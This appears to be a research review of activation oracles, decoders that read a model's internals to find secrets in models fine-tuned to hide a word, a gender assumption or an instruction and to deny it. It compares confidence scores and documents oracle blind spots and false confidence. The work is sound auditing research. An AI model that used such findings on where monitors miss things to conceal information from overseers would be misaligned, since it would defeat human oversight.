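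Comparisons with text-only readers leave open the possibility that the oracle occasionally reads the target's state. Jakkli and colleagues asked a language model the same questions about backtracking, giving it only the tokens whose activations the oracle had read. It got none of 181 right, but got 51 right when it was also given the user's prompt. In a second test, they took the roughly 230 correct and specific explanations that the oracle had given for 2,300 points of backtracking, and discarded those that a language model could produce from the preceding text. About 100 remained, or about 4% of the 2,300 points. A few of these may be lucky guesses, but the filter would also have discarded any case where the oracle read the target's state and the text happened to give the same answer.

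### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues offer the best evidence against text inversion as a complete explanation. They tested activation oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues, using prompts that ask for the secret and that the models deflect. On the secret-word task, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses a model's internals).

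All 20 targets received the same prompts, so even perfect recovery of the prompt would not reveal which word belonged to which target. The oracle's own knowledge wouldn't help either, because the researchers had assigned the words arbitrarily and the oracle had never trained on these models. It could do better than the 5% expected from a constant answer only by using differences between the targets' activations.

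A second set of models had learned to assume that the user was male or female, and to deny having this information. The prompt was "What gender do you have on file for me?", which again does not contain the answer. The oracle was right 97% of the time with activations from the whole prompt and 99.5% of the time with those from the last ten tokens. With equal numbers of male and female cases, always giving the same answer would score 50%.

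The third secret was an instruction that the target follows without revealing it. The oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. This result is less useful for ruling out text inversion, because the prompt does contain the instruction, written in base64, a standard and reversible way to encode text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large language models can often decode base64, so an oracle could in principle recover the string and decode it, although Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. Recovering the instruction this way would be difficult, since a few wrong characters would garble it.

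They also ran a test that removes the text more directly. They fine-tuned models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. Both the fine-tuned and original models then read the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the difference between their activations was injected into the oracle. Subtraction cancels most of what the activations share, including the text. The oracle was asked "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which doesn't mention any topic.

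An automated auditor that read ten of the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying roughly the right subject, such as finance. An earlier method that needed tuning for each task scored about the same. In some runs the auditor could also question the models, so its score may not be due entirely to the oracle's descriptions, but auditors that could only question the models scored slightly lower.

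The gap between 21% and 4% on the secret words depends partly on the method used for comparison. The best earlier white-box method for this task built on the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into next-token probabilities. Cywiński and colleagues explain that such a method is at a particular disadvantage here because fine-tuning strongly suppresses the English token for the secret word. They got better results by prompting the models to reveal the word in another language. The best black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, had the model continue an unfinished user message such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or exceeded it on only two of the three secrets.

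The oracle's wrong answers are also hard to interpret. According to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret internally, so the secret is represented in only a fraction of the runs. Some of the 79% of answers that were wrong may therefore come from activations that did not contain the secret word.

### Differences between the decoders and the tasks

Li and colleagues got their negative results with Patchscopes and with decoders trained only on the LatentQA data, using target models of about 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues tested more broadly trained oracles on their own version of PersonaQA. This version has 100 people and only shuffled facts, so an oracle can't guess the answers from the names, but the answers are still familiar words.

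Their open-weight oracles reached 14%, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so a constant guess would also score about 3% to 5%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles extracted information from the activations that was in neither the text nor their own knowledge, though they missed most of it. Scoring the oracles' wrong answers against the stereotyped facts, as Li and colleagues did, would show how often they guessed from the name.

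Broader training can't fully explain the difference. On the secret-word task, the decoder trained only on the LatentQA data matched the oracle's 21% when it read the right token. The same kind of decoder that failed on fictional people can therefore report information that isn't in the text. How strongly the target model represents the information probably matters more. Representing the secret word is useful to a model trained to give hints about it in every game, whereas a model trained on text about 72 people doesn't need to represent one person's favorite drink when it processes that person's name.

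In another result that fits this account, Jakkli and colleagues steered a model by adding a small amount of a "pirate" direction to its activations, too little to visibly affect its writing. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. The same team's oracle had failed to detect that a problem lacked a key fact. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may similarly add a large constant shift to the test models' activations. If so, success on secret words would show that oracles can detect a strong, persistent addition, but it would be weaker evidence that they can track what an unmodified model is processing at one step of its reasoning.

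For that second kind of question, the best evidence for the oracles is the backtracking test by Bauer and colleagues, in which an oracle given 50 activations beat the same model given the full text. The oracle's scores were still low, and a language model assigned them. Someone studying why an ordinary model backtracked is better off giving the transcript to a text-only reader first and counting only what the oracle adds to that reader's answer.

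## Confidence scores and calibration

Checking every answer against a text-only reader is slow. A confidence score would let an auditor act on the answers most likely to be correct and set the rest aside. Even an oracle that is right only one time in five would be useful if its scores showed which answers were correct.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five kinds of score on the secret-word task, with 6,000 readouts per method for each of four oracles.

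### Calibration error and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

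where n is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. In an invented example, an oracle gives ten answers and gets five right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The example has 25 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

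A confidence score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the oracle gave all ten answers a confidence of 50%, the ECE would be a perfect 0, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because the scores wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it gave 99% to the right answers and 98% to the wrong ones, the AUROC would be 1 and the ECE about 0.49. An auditor deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a low ECE, while one with time to follow up ten out of a hundred answers mostly needs a high AUROC.

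### The five scores compared

The simplest score is the probability of the answer word when the oracle writes its likeliest answer.

To measure confidence by agreement, the researchers ask the same query 20 times with random sampling, take the most common answer, and use its share of the 20 answers as the confidence score.

Two methods measure the oracle's confidence by adding the question "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" after it has answered, while the activations are still in place. In one, the oracle writes a number. In the other, the code computes the probability of each of five replies, from "very low" to "very high", and the probability of "very high" can serve as the score.

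Candidate scoring computes the probability of each of the 20 secret words as the answer, then divides each probability by their total. The word with the highest result is the answer, and that result is its confidence. This method involves no free writing.

Torrielli and colleagues report these results, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
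|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |

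Candidate scoring has the best AUROC on every oracle, and the written number has the worst ECE and AUROC on every oracle. No method has the best ECE on all of them. The lowest ECE in the table, 0.037 for answer probability on Gemma-2-9B, comes with a weak AUROC of 0.666.

A low ECE can also be partly luck. For the confidence labels, the researchers tried three ways of turning the five probabilities into one score. With the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, all three ranked the answers about equally well, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.82, but their ECEs were 0.07, 0.26 and 0.33. The method with the lowest ECE there had an ECE of 0.425 on Qwen3-8B.

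### Generic words and candidate scoring

Candidate scoring also raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 43% to 55% on Gemma-3-27B. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition, a term from research on ordinary language models. A model that writes freely divides its probability among everything it could write, and generic words take a share that could have gone to the right answer.

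Suppose that the target's secret word is "moon" and that the oracle's probabilities are these:

| Answer | Probability in free text | Confidence with candidate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 45% | – |
| word | 20% | – |
| moon | 15% | 75% |
| ship | 3% | 15% |
| The other 18 candidates | 2% | 10% |
| Anything else | 15% | – |

In free text, the most likely answer is "secret". The candidates' probabilities add up to 20%, so candidate scoring gives "moon" a confidence of 15/20, or 75%.

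Wording matters here because the competing words often come from the query. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" contains both "secret" and "word". Other competing words, such as "password", come from the target prompt. Rewording the query could therefore change both the answer and its confidence without changing how strongly the activations favor "moon" over "ship".

For every oracle, almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and candidate scoring picked the secret word in 32% to 48% of those cases. Even sampling 20 answers per readout missed the secret word in 44% to 64% of all readouts. Candidate scoring picked it in 23% to 30% of those cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

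Competition from generic words may not be the whole explanation, because the list also supplies information. An early version of the paper describes wrong answers close in meaning to the secret, such as "fire" for "flame" and "music" for "song". The list contains "flame" and "song" but not "fire" or "music", so it rules out these near-synonyms. An auditor's list might well contain both "fire" and "flame".

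Dividing by the total also hides whether the right answer is missing from the list. If "moon" were left off the list in the example, the remaining candidates would total 5%, and "ship" would get a confidence of 60%. The auditor could check the total before dividing, but a small total doesn't prove that the answer is missing, since generic words can take up most of the probability even when the answer is on the list.

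### Keeping only the answers that recur

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers to the same query and keep the result only if at least 80% agree. On the secret-word task, the oracle's accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and the oracle answered 94.3% of those correctly.

Out of 1,000 items, the unfiltered oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. It removes nearly all the errors, but also about 283 (61%) of the correct answers. That may suit a researcher who wants a few solid leads. But an auditor checking whether a model hides information could miss a secret with each correct answer removed, and when the filter keeps no answer for an item, that is no evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

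With a list of candidates, an auditor would do better with a simpler filter that keeps every free-text answer on the list and discards the rest, since almost no wrong answer in the experiments by Torrielli and colleagues named a candidate. On Qwen3-8B, this filter would keep about 43% of the answers, including all the correct ones, and around 97% of those kept would be right. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested different oracles. Candidate scoring can do better still when filtered by confidence. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of its answers, nearly all of them were right on every oracle.

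The 80% threshold isn't universal, because agreement depends on the sampling temperature, the number that each logit is divided by before the logits are turned into probabilities. A low temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. On Gemma-2-9B at a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was 22% and the ECE was 0.61, which implies that average agreement was roughly 83%. Raising the temperature to 1.75 reduced the ECE to 0.04, while accuracy fell only to 20%. The oracle was wrong about as often at both temperatures, but it repeated its errors more consistently at the lower one.

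The best temperature also varies by oracle, from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to at least 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B, where the ECE was still falling at the highest temperature tested. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement on a few labeled secret words equals accuracy on those words. With ten labeled words, this method reduced the ECE on Gemma-2-9B from about 0.18 at the default temperature of 1.0 to 0.07. On Qwen3-8B, where the default was already best, choosing a temperature from five labeled words raised the ECE slightly, to 0.075.

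Adding samples improves calibration less after about ten. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240 with three samples, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with 20. Accuracy was also lower with three samples (29%) than with 20 (40%), because the most common of three random answers is often not the most common overall.

### Why the written number fails

In one pair of readouts from Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the target's secret word, "blue", correctly once and incorrectly once. It gave its confidence as 100 both times, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

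When asked for its confidence, the Gemma-2-9B oracle answered 100 nearly every time. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers got slightly higher confidence scores on average than right ones. According to Torrielli and colleagues, a high number almost always follows a question about confidence in ordinary chat data, and the oracle repeats that pattern whatever the activations contain. They note that ordinary language models without injected activations have the same problem.

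The oracle's probabilities for the confidence labels contain some information about correctness. "Very high" was the most likely label for nearly every readout on every oracle, so an oracle that wrote out its label would be no more useful than one that wrote a number. But the probability of "very high" tended to be greater for right answers. With the best way of combining the labels, AUROC was about 0.82 on three oracles and 0.68 on Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.957 in an early pilot with 30 readouts, which is a reason for caution about other small tests of confidence.

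Researchers can also ask the oracle about the target's confidence instead of its own. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* in detail and found three factual errors among 14 details. They then asked the oracle, "Are you confident that the statement in this text is accurate?", at different points in the description. It flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Three statements picked at random from the 14 would include at least two errors about 9% of the time, and asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well as the oracle. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the oracle could detect the target's doubts, not that its own confidence was calibrated, since an oracle can be very confident and still be wrong about whether the target is unsure.

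### Differences between secret words and queries

Average calibration says little about any one target, because some secrets are much easier to read than others. These are some of the accuracies for the most common of 20 sampled answers:

| Secret word | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 83% | 38% | 62% | 47% |
| blue | 18% | 50% | 16% | 56% |
| rock | 12% | 17% | 9% | 59% |
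| flame | 30% | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| wave | 17% | 11% | 0% | 47% |
| song | 15% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

"Song" is hard for all four oracles, but "rock" is one of the hardest words for Qwen3-8B and one of the easiest for Gemma-3-27B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same secrets will be hard on different models.

The 6,000 readouts are far from independent, because the 300 for each word come from the same fine-tuned target and tend to succeed or fail together. For Qwen3-8B, treating every readout as independent gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 41% for overall accuracy. Calculating the interval from the 20 word accuracies gives about 30% to 50%, which is more realistic for a new secret of the same kind.

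Calibration also varies with the words. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only "snow" and "ship", two of the easier words for Qwen3-8B, the ECE of agreement rose from 0.057 to 0.213. Lowering the temperature, which raises agreement, reduced the ECE to 0.139, so agreement must have understated accuracy for these words. The same scale would probably overstate accuracy for a hard word such as "rock".

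The paper does not report separate results for the three queries. As a check, it recalculates the comparisons between methods 1,000 times, each time drawing words, target prompts and queries at random with repeats allowed. Each of these comparisons, including candidate scoring's AUROC lead over answer probability and agreement, had the same direction in at least 98% of the draws.

Any particular query would fill all three places in about one draw in 27, or 3.7%, so if one query consistently reversed a comparison, that comparison should have failed at least that often. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't seem to depend on a single wording, though this evidence is indirect. Accuracy or calibration could still differ widely between the queries, as long as all the methods rose and fell together.

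### Rescaling with labeled cases

With labeled cases, a researcher can correct a badly calibrated score. If answers with 30% confidence are right half the time, a fitted curve can map 30% to 50%. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve whose only constraint is that it never falls as the original score rises. If a wrong answer originally scored higher than a right one, such a curve can't reverse their order, so rescaling improves ECE without meaningfully improving the ranking.

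Torrielli and colleagues tested this in two ways. They fitted the curve on a random half of the readouts and tested it on the other half, or fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten. For answer probability, isotonic regression changed the ECE as follows:

| Oracle | Random halves, before | Random halves, after | New words, before | New words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.021 | 0.172 | 0.127 |
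| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 | 0.019 | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.184 | 0.038 |

When the readouts are split randomly into halves, rescaling works almost perfectly, and answer probability requires one generation where agreement requires 20. But both halves contain readouts from the same targets, and an auditor with labels for half of a target's readouts would already know its secret. The test on new words is closer to an audit. In that test, rescaling works well on two oracles, helps a little on Qwen3-8B and worsens calibration on Gemma-2-9B. The test used only one division of the words, so another division could have given a different pattern.

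The results for the written number show why random halves make the method look better than it is and why a low ECE isn't enough. On Qwen3-8B, rescaling the number with random halves reduced the ECE from 0.579 to 0.007, although its AUROC was only 0.516. The curve replaced numbers near 100 with the oracle's overall accuracy of about 41%, so the rescaled numbers were well calibrated but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

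On new words, an ECE of 0.217 remained, probably because the oracle was less accurate on them than on the words used for fitting. The oracle nearly always wrote a number close to 100, so the original ECE of 0.691 on the ten test words implies an accuracy of about 31%. Overall accuracy was 41%, so accuracy on the ten words used for fitting must have been about 52%. The fitted curve therefore mapped scores near 100 to about 52%, some 21 points too high for the test words.

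### High agreement on a wrong answer

All the samples behind an agreement score use the same query. As their number grows, agreement approaches

max P(y | q, h),

the probability of the likeliest answer y at the chosen temperature, for that particular q. It shows how consistently the oracle answers this wording, and a strong default answer can be very consistent. If an oracle predicts "10" for every arithmetic problem, as it did in the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, more samples will mostly produce more tens.

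Agreement can be high under each of several wordings even when the wordings lead to different answers. In this invented example, the activations are the same and the secret word is "moon":

| Query | 20 sampled answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase A | moon 18, secret 2 | 90% for "moon" |
| Paraphrase B | star 16, moon 4 | 80% for "star" |
| Paraphrase C | star 15, moon 5 | 75% for "star" |
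| All three | star 31, moon 27, secret 2 | 52% for "star" |

An auditor who used only paraphrase B would see 80% agreement on the wrong word, enough to pass the filter that Bauer and colleagues use. "Star" is still the most common answer when all 60 are pooled, but agreement falls to 52%, so the filter would reject it.

Neither Bauer and colleagues nor Torrielli and colleagues tested agreement across paraphrases, but Torrielli and colleagues did sample 20 answers to each of three queries about the same activations. Pooling these 60 answers per case would show whether agreement across wordings predicts correctness better than agreement within a single wording. A fair test would compare the pooled answers with 60 answers to one query, to control for sample size.

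Pooling could also make the score worse. If one wording works and the others mostly produce generic answers, agreement will be low even when the good wording is reliable. In Jo's car-wash experiment, the most open query recovered 2 of 16 recommendations and the closed one recovered 11, so weighting them equally would have diluted the better query's results. Paraphrases can also produce the same default answer, especially if they all contain the word "secret".

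In a related experiment, Torrielli and colleagues kept the query fixed and varied the injection strength, using five values from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default. Agreement among the five answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on Qwen3-8B, 0.73 on Qwen3.6-27B, 0.50 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.68 on Gemma-3-27B. Ordinary agreement had a higher AUROC on all four models, though it used 20 answers. Varying another part of the setup therefore doesn't necessarily improve the confidence score, and rewording the query might not either.

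### Auditing without candidates or labels

Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by agreement over 20 samples at the default temperature of 1.0 when an auditor has neither a list of possible answers nor any labeled cases. In their tests, this gave an ECE between 0.06 and 0.18 and an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. This is the best available option, but the auditor cannot tell whether a particular case is nearer the good or the bad end of those ranges.

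Two choices in the experiment also helped even this method. The researchers reduced each output to whichever of the 20 secret words it contained, or to its first word if it contained none. Without the list, the same rule would turn "The secret word is moon" into "The", and different answers with the same opening would count as agreement. On three of the four oracles, the researchers also chose the layer by its accuracy on the task. The results for agreement might be quite different at half depth on Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was only 6%.

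An auditor could build a candidate list from the oracle's free-text answers and then score each candidate. A list built from 20 samples of one readout would often lack the secret word, which appeared in none of the samples in 44% to 64% of cases. Collecting answers over many target prompts should help with a word like "rock" on Qwen3-8B, which the oracle names in 12% of readouts. It may not help with "wave" or "song" on Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy was 0% over 300 readouts for each word.

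Planting secrets in copies of the target model also creates labeled cases. Torrielli and colleagues needed about two hours on one data-center GPU to train each secret-word model, so five labeled words would take about ten hours. This method requires access to the model's weights, and it calibrates the oracle for planted nouns. The oracle may describe a hidden goal, however, in a paragraph that is partly right, and two such paragraphs can make the same claim in different words. Measuring agreement would then require splitting each answer into claims and matching them, and nobody has yet tested whether the resulting scores are calibrated.

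## How training shapes vague answers, errors and blind spots

Some answers are too vague to check, so a confidence score for them means little. Jakkli and colleagues had Claude Opus grade the oracle's answers in 77 readouts from 33 pieces of a model's reasoning, on subjects from geometry to logic puzzles. It classed 38 of the answers (49.4%) as vague or generic. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, at about 38% to 60%. Vague answers appeared with every type and phrasing of question they tried.

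Other answers were specific but wrong. When the target model was working out how many ways plates can be arranged in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". Training can cause both vague answers and specific errors, because it teaches a decoder what answers usually look like as well as how to read activations.

### Habits learned without activations

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates these two kinds of learning. Its decoder reads another model's activations through an adapter, a small network that converts an activation into vectors the decoder can process like words. The researchers fine-tuned the adapter and decoder together on questions and answers, then removed the adapter's output so that the decoder received only the question. The decoder still did substantially better on classification questions than it had before fine-tuning, because it had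 learned the format and the usual answers. On questions about specific facts or the gist of a text, it did much worse than the complete system.

Bauer and colleagues think that training on the LatentQA data causes problems of this kind in activation oracles. They argue that the activations often lack the detail needed to answer a question, so the decoder can do little except recover text or guess.

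The training objective makes this plausible. Training minimizes the average of

−log P(y | q, h),

which is lowest when the decoder gives each answer y the probability with which it occurs in the data for that query q and those activations h. If h contains nothing relevant, the best strategy is to reproduce how often each answer follows q in general.

Suppose half the training answers to a question are "politely" and the other half are 50 different details, each making up 1% of the total. A decoder that can't read the answer from h will write "politely" if it always picks the most likely answer. If it samples, it will give one of the details half the time, and that detail will be right only 1% of the time. The same missing information can therefore produce a vague answer or an invented one. Admitting ignorance would raise the loss, because no training answer does so.

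### Questions about reasoning that comes later

Bauer and colleagues replaced LatentQA with questions about the target's own reasoning. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split a reasoning trace from the target in two and write a question about the later part. The oracle has to answer it from activations over the earlier part. They told Sonnet to choose questions that are hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from its activations. In the conference version, they call these aims "targetedness" and "solvability".

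Sonnet is given only text, however, so it has to guess what the activations contain. If the target's next step is not yet determined, training on a question about that step rewards guessing, as training on the old questions did.

The researchers tested each change on a benchmark of eleven tasks, with scores adjusted for chance. All runs used 50 million tokens of training data.

| Training recipe | Overall score |
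|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, but predicting tokens in the target's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.274 |
| Original, but with the new questions instead of LatentQA | 0.310 |
| All changes, including more layers and stronger injection | 0.435 |

The new questions account for about a third of the total gain, more than any other change. That is a large effect given that LatentQA supplied only 6.4% of the examples in the original training mix. Bauer and colleagues had expected more from predicting tokens in the target's own reasoning, because they thought predicting web text requires little knowledge of what the target is thinking. The two changes overlap, since the new questions also come from the target's reasoning.

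The evidence on layers is less consistent. In the full paper, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score by 0.025, and supplying five adjacent layers raised it by 0.05. But in the conference abstract, oracles given several layers had a lower training loss and did not do substantially better on the tests.

Specificity rose from 0.076 with the old oracle to 0.205 with the new one, so the new oracle is clearly less vague but still far from reliably specific. This score also came from a language model judge, and Bauer and colleagues warn in their blog post that Claude judges vagueness poorly and that the measure may not be very useful.

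The score for avoiding hallucination, which combines four tests covering obvious errors, the subject of the problem, missing information and hidden numbers, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Hallucination initially got worse when the new questions were introduced, and the paper doesn't make clear whether 68.8% is the original oracle's score or the low point after that change. Bauer and colleagues attribute the initial worsening to more specific claims, which give a judge more to mark as false.

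Comparing two oracles by their hallucination rates alone is misleading, because vague answers don't count as hallucinations. If one oracle gives 80 vague answers, 10 correct details and 10 false ones, and another gives 20 vague answers, 50 correct details and 30 false ones, the first hallucinates in 10% of cases and the second in 30%. But 50% of the first oracle's specific answers are false, compared with 37.5% of the second's. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar tension in natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions became more informative during training but also contained more unsupported claims.

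Overall, Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. In one early run, a model they trained to use the preceding text instead of activations performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, it would mean that the new training made the oracle better at reading reasoning without giving it much information that isn't in the text.

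### Attempts to reward better answers

Bauer and colleagues also tried to train out vagueness and hallucination directly. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The results were unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into a narrow range of answers. A language model judged which answer in each pair was better, but its judgments were unreliable even with explicit criteria.

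They then tried a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge rewarded answers that followed instructions, made a specific and falsifiable claim, added some insight and were not obviously wrong. It also checked whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context.

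None of these criteria requires the answer to be true of the target. An oracle could pass the last check by inventing a different plausible detail for each context. The paper reports improvements on some tests and losses on others, while the blog post reports no significant gains and calls this use of a language-model judge "a bit doomed". Bauer and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning promising if someone can build tasks with checkable answers. But reliable checks are hard to design. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested how well a model could rebuild the activations from a decoder's descriptions, and found that training decoders to pass this test led to collapse or to gaming the test.

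Training on narrow tasks provides checkable answers, but Bauer and colleagues' oracle only matched linear probes on those tasks and never significantly beat them. Training on one task at a time also made the oracle forget the others, so they recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* measured this kind of forgetting by training a decoder on classification and summarization, then only on factual questions. The second stage raised the similarity in meaning between the decoder's answers and the reference answers from 0.143 to 0.366 on factual questions, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.195 on the original tasks. Training on everything together gave 0.361 on factual questions and 0.314 on the original tasks, so the tasks did not really conflict. An auditor who fine-tunes an oracle for one kind of question may make it worse at others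 without noticing.

### Oracles that can't name one word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle more on a particular target made it worse at reading that target. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy, and a base oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. All the oracles used the same standard questions and texts, and only the model that supplied the activations differed.

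The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word, averaged over the five words. The targets here had trained only on the game and would give hints.

| What the target wrote | Base oracle | Oracles trained on other words' models | Oracle trained on the same word's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| A reply to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| A reply after a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
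| A fixed neutral sentence, such as "Okay, got it." | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| A reply to an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whenever any oracle could name a word, the one trained on that word's model did worst. But the loss was more general on neutral sentences, which contain no clues, where the oracles trained on other words' models also failed almost completely. Much of those oracles' 71% on hints may therefore come from recovering the clues and solving the riddle.

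A likely explanation is that each oracle learned to ignore whatever all its training activations had in common. Fine-tuning on the game leaves a trace of the secret word in a target's activations even when the model reads ordinary text. The trace doesn't help answer ordinary questions, and an oracle that mentioned "leaf" because of it would nearly always be wrong, so training would teach the oracle to ignore it. If all the game models also share a trace of the game itself, learning to ignore that trace would explain why the other oracles lost some ability too.

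The size of the effect depends on the target's fine-tuning. When half of the fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations, the three figures for hint prompts were 78%, 73% and 66%. The gap remained large for neutral sentences, where the figures were 84%, 33% and 15%. For targets that had learned to refuse requests for the word, the figures for hint prompts were 44%, 39% and 37%, too close together to show much of a blind spot.

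Bersia and Gaintseva also tested a target with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". When reading activations from hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 6.0% and "moon" 32.0%. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave them 1.1% and 23.9%, and the one trained on the "moon" model gave them 6.9% and 14.3%. All three read the same activations, so the differences must come from the oracles.

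### Evidence that the word is still inside the oracle

An oracle could fail because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't write it. Bersia and Gaintseva present three kinds of evidence for the second explanation.

On hint prompts, linear probes trained on the oracles' own activations identified which of the five words the target was hiding with about 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The probes reached this accuracy in layers near the top of every oracle, including the oracles that usually failed to name their own word.

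The probes may not be detecting the word itself. Each word has only two target models in this test, and both supplied training and test examples, so a probe could learn to recognize the individual models. The probes also read activations averaged over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so if an oracle regularly wrote "tree" for a "leaf" model, a probe could learn that "tree" means "leaf". According to the paper, the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4. If both figures are right, the probes at layer 4 must have relied on the written answer.

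The vocabulary readout tests for the word more directly. It applies the logit lens to the oracle's activations and finds the secret word's rank among all 151,936 vocabulary tokens. On hints from the "leaf" model, the median rank of "leaf" near the final layer was 3 in the base oracle, 68 in the oracle trained on the "moon" model and 8,788 in the one trained on the "leaf" model. The fall in rank was small in the early layers, started to grow around the middle and grew sharply towards the end, as one would expect if the oracle receives the word but diverts it from its output.

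Only the layer ablations test the oracle by changing it. The researchers switched off the oracle's added training weights in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word. Switching them off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words. For "flag" it rose from 25% to about 73%, close to the base oracle's 76%. For "leaf" it rose from 14% to about 29%, less than half of the base oracle's 63%. Switching off the added weights in the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero for every word.

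This is good evidence that the middle layers contribute to the failure, although each figure comes from only 20 readouts. Bersia and Gaintseva tested each oracle only on its own word, so the same change might also raise the probability of words that the oracle names easily. In that case, the middle layers would be reducing the probability of secret words in general.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), further training on a secret-word task had opposite effects on how often the descriptions for two models used words about the game. These words became less common for Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper interprets as a shift from describing the concealment to naming the secret. They became more common for Gemma-3-12B, mostly at the token position used in training, where their rate rose from about 20% to 50%. What a decoder learns to report seems to depend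 on both its training reward and the model it reads.

### What a failure to find something means

An oracle with a blind spot rarely gives any sign that it has missed something, and usually names another word, often with high confidence. In one set of hint readouts from the "leaf" model, the base oracle gave its top answer a probability of 80%. The oracle trained on that model gave its top answer 86%, but gave "leaf" only 28%. On targets trained to refuse, the fine-tuned oracles had much higher confidence than the base oracle in every condition, so a filter based on confidence could favor the oracle with the blind spot.

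How much a failure to name a word should reassure an auditor depends on how often the oracle names it when it is there. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model is hiding "moon", and the oracle never names "moon" by mistake. If it names the word with probability s when the secret is present, the chance that the secret is there after the oracle has failed to name it is

(1 − s)/(2 − s).

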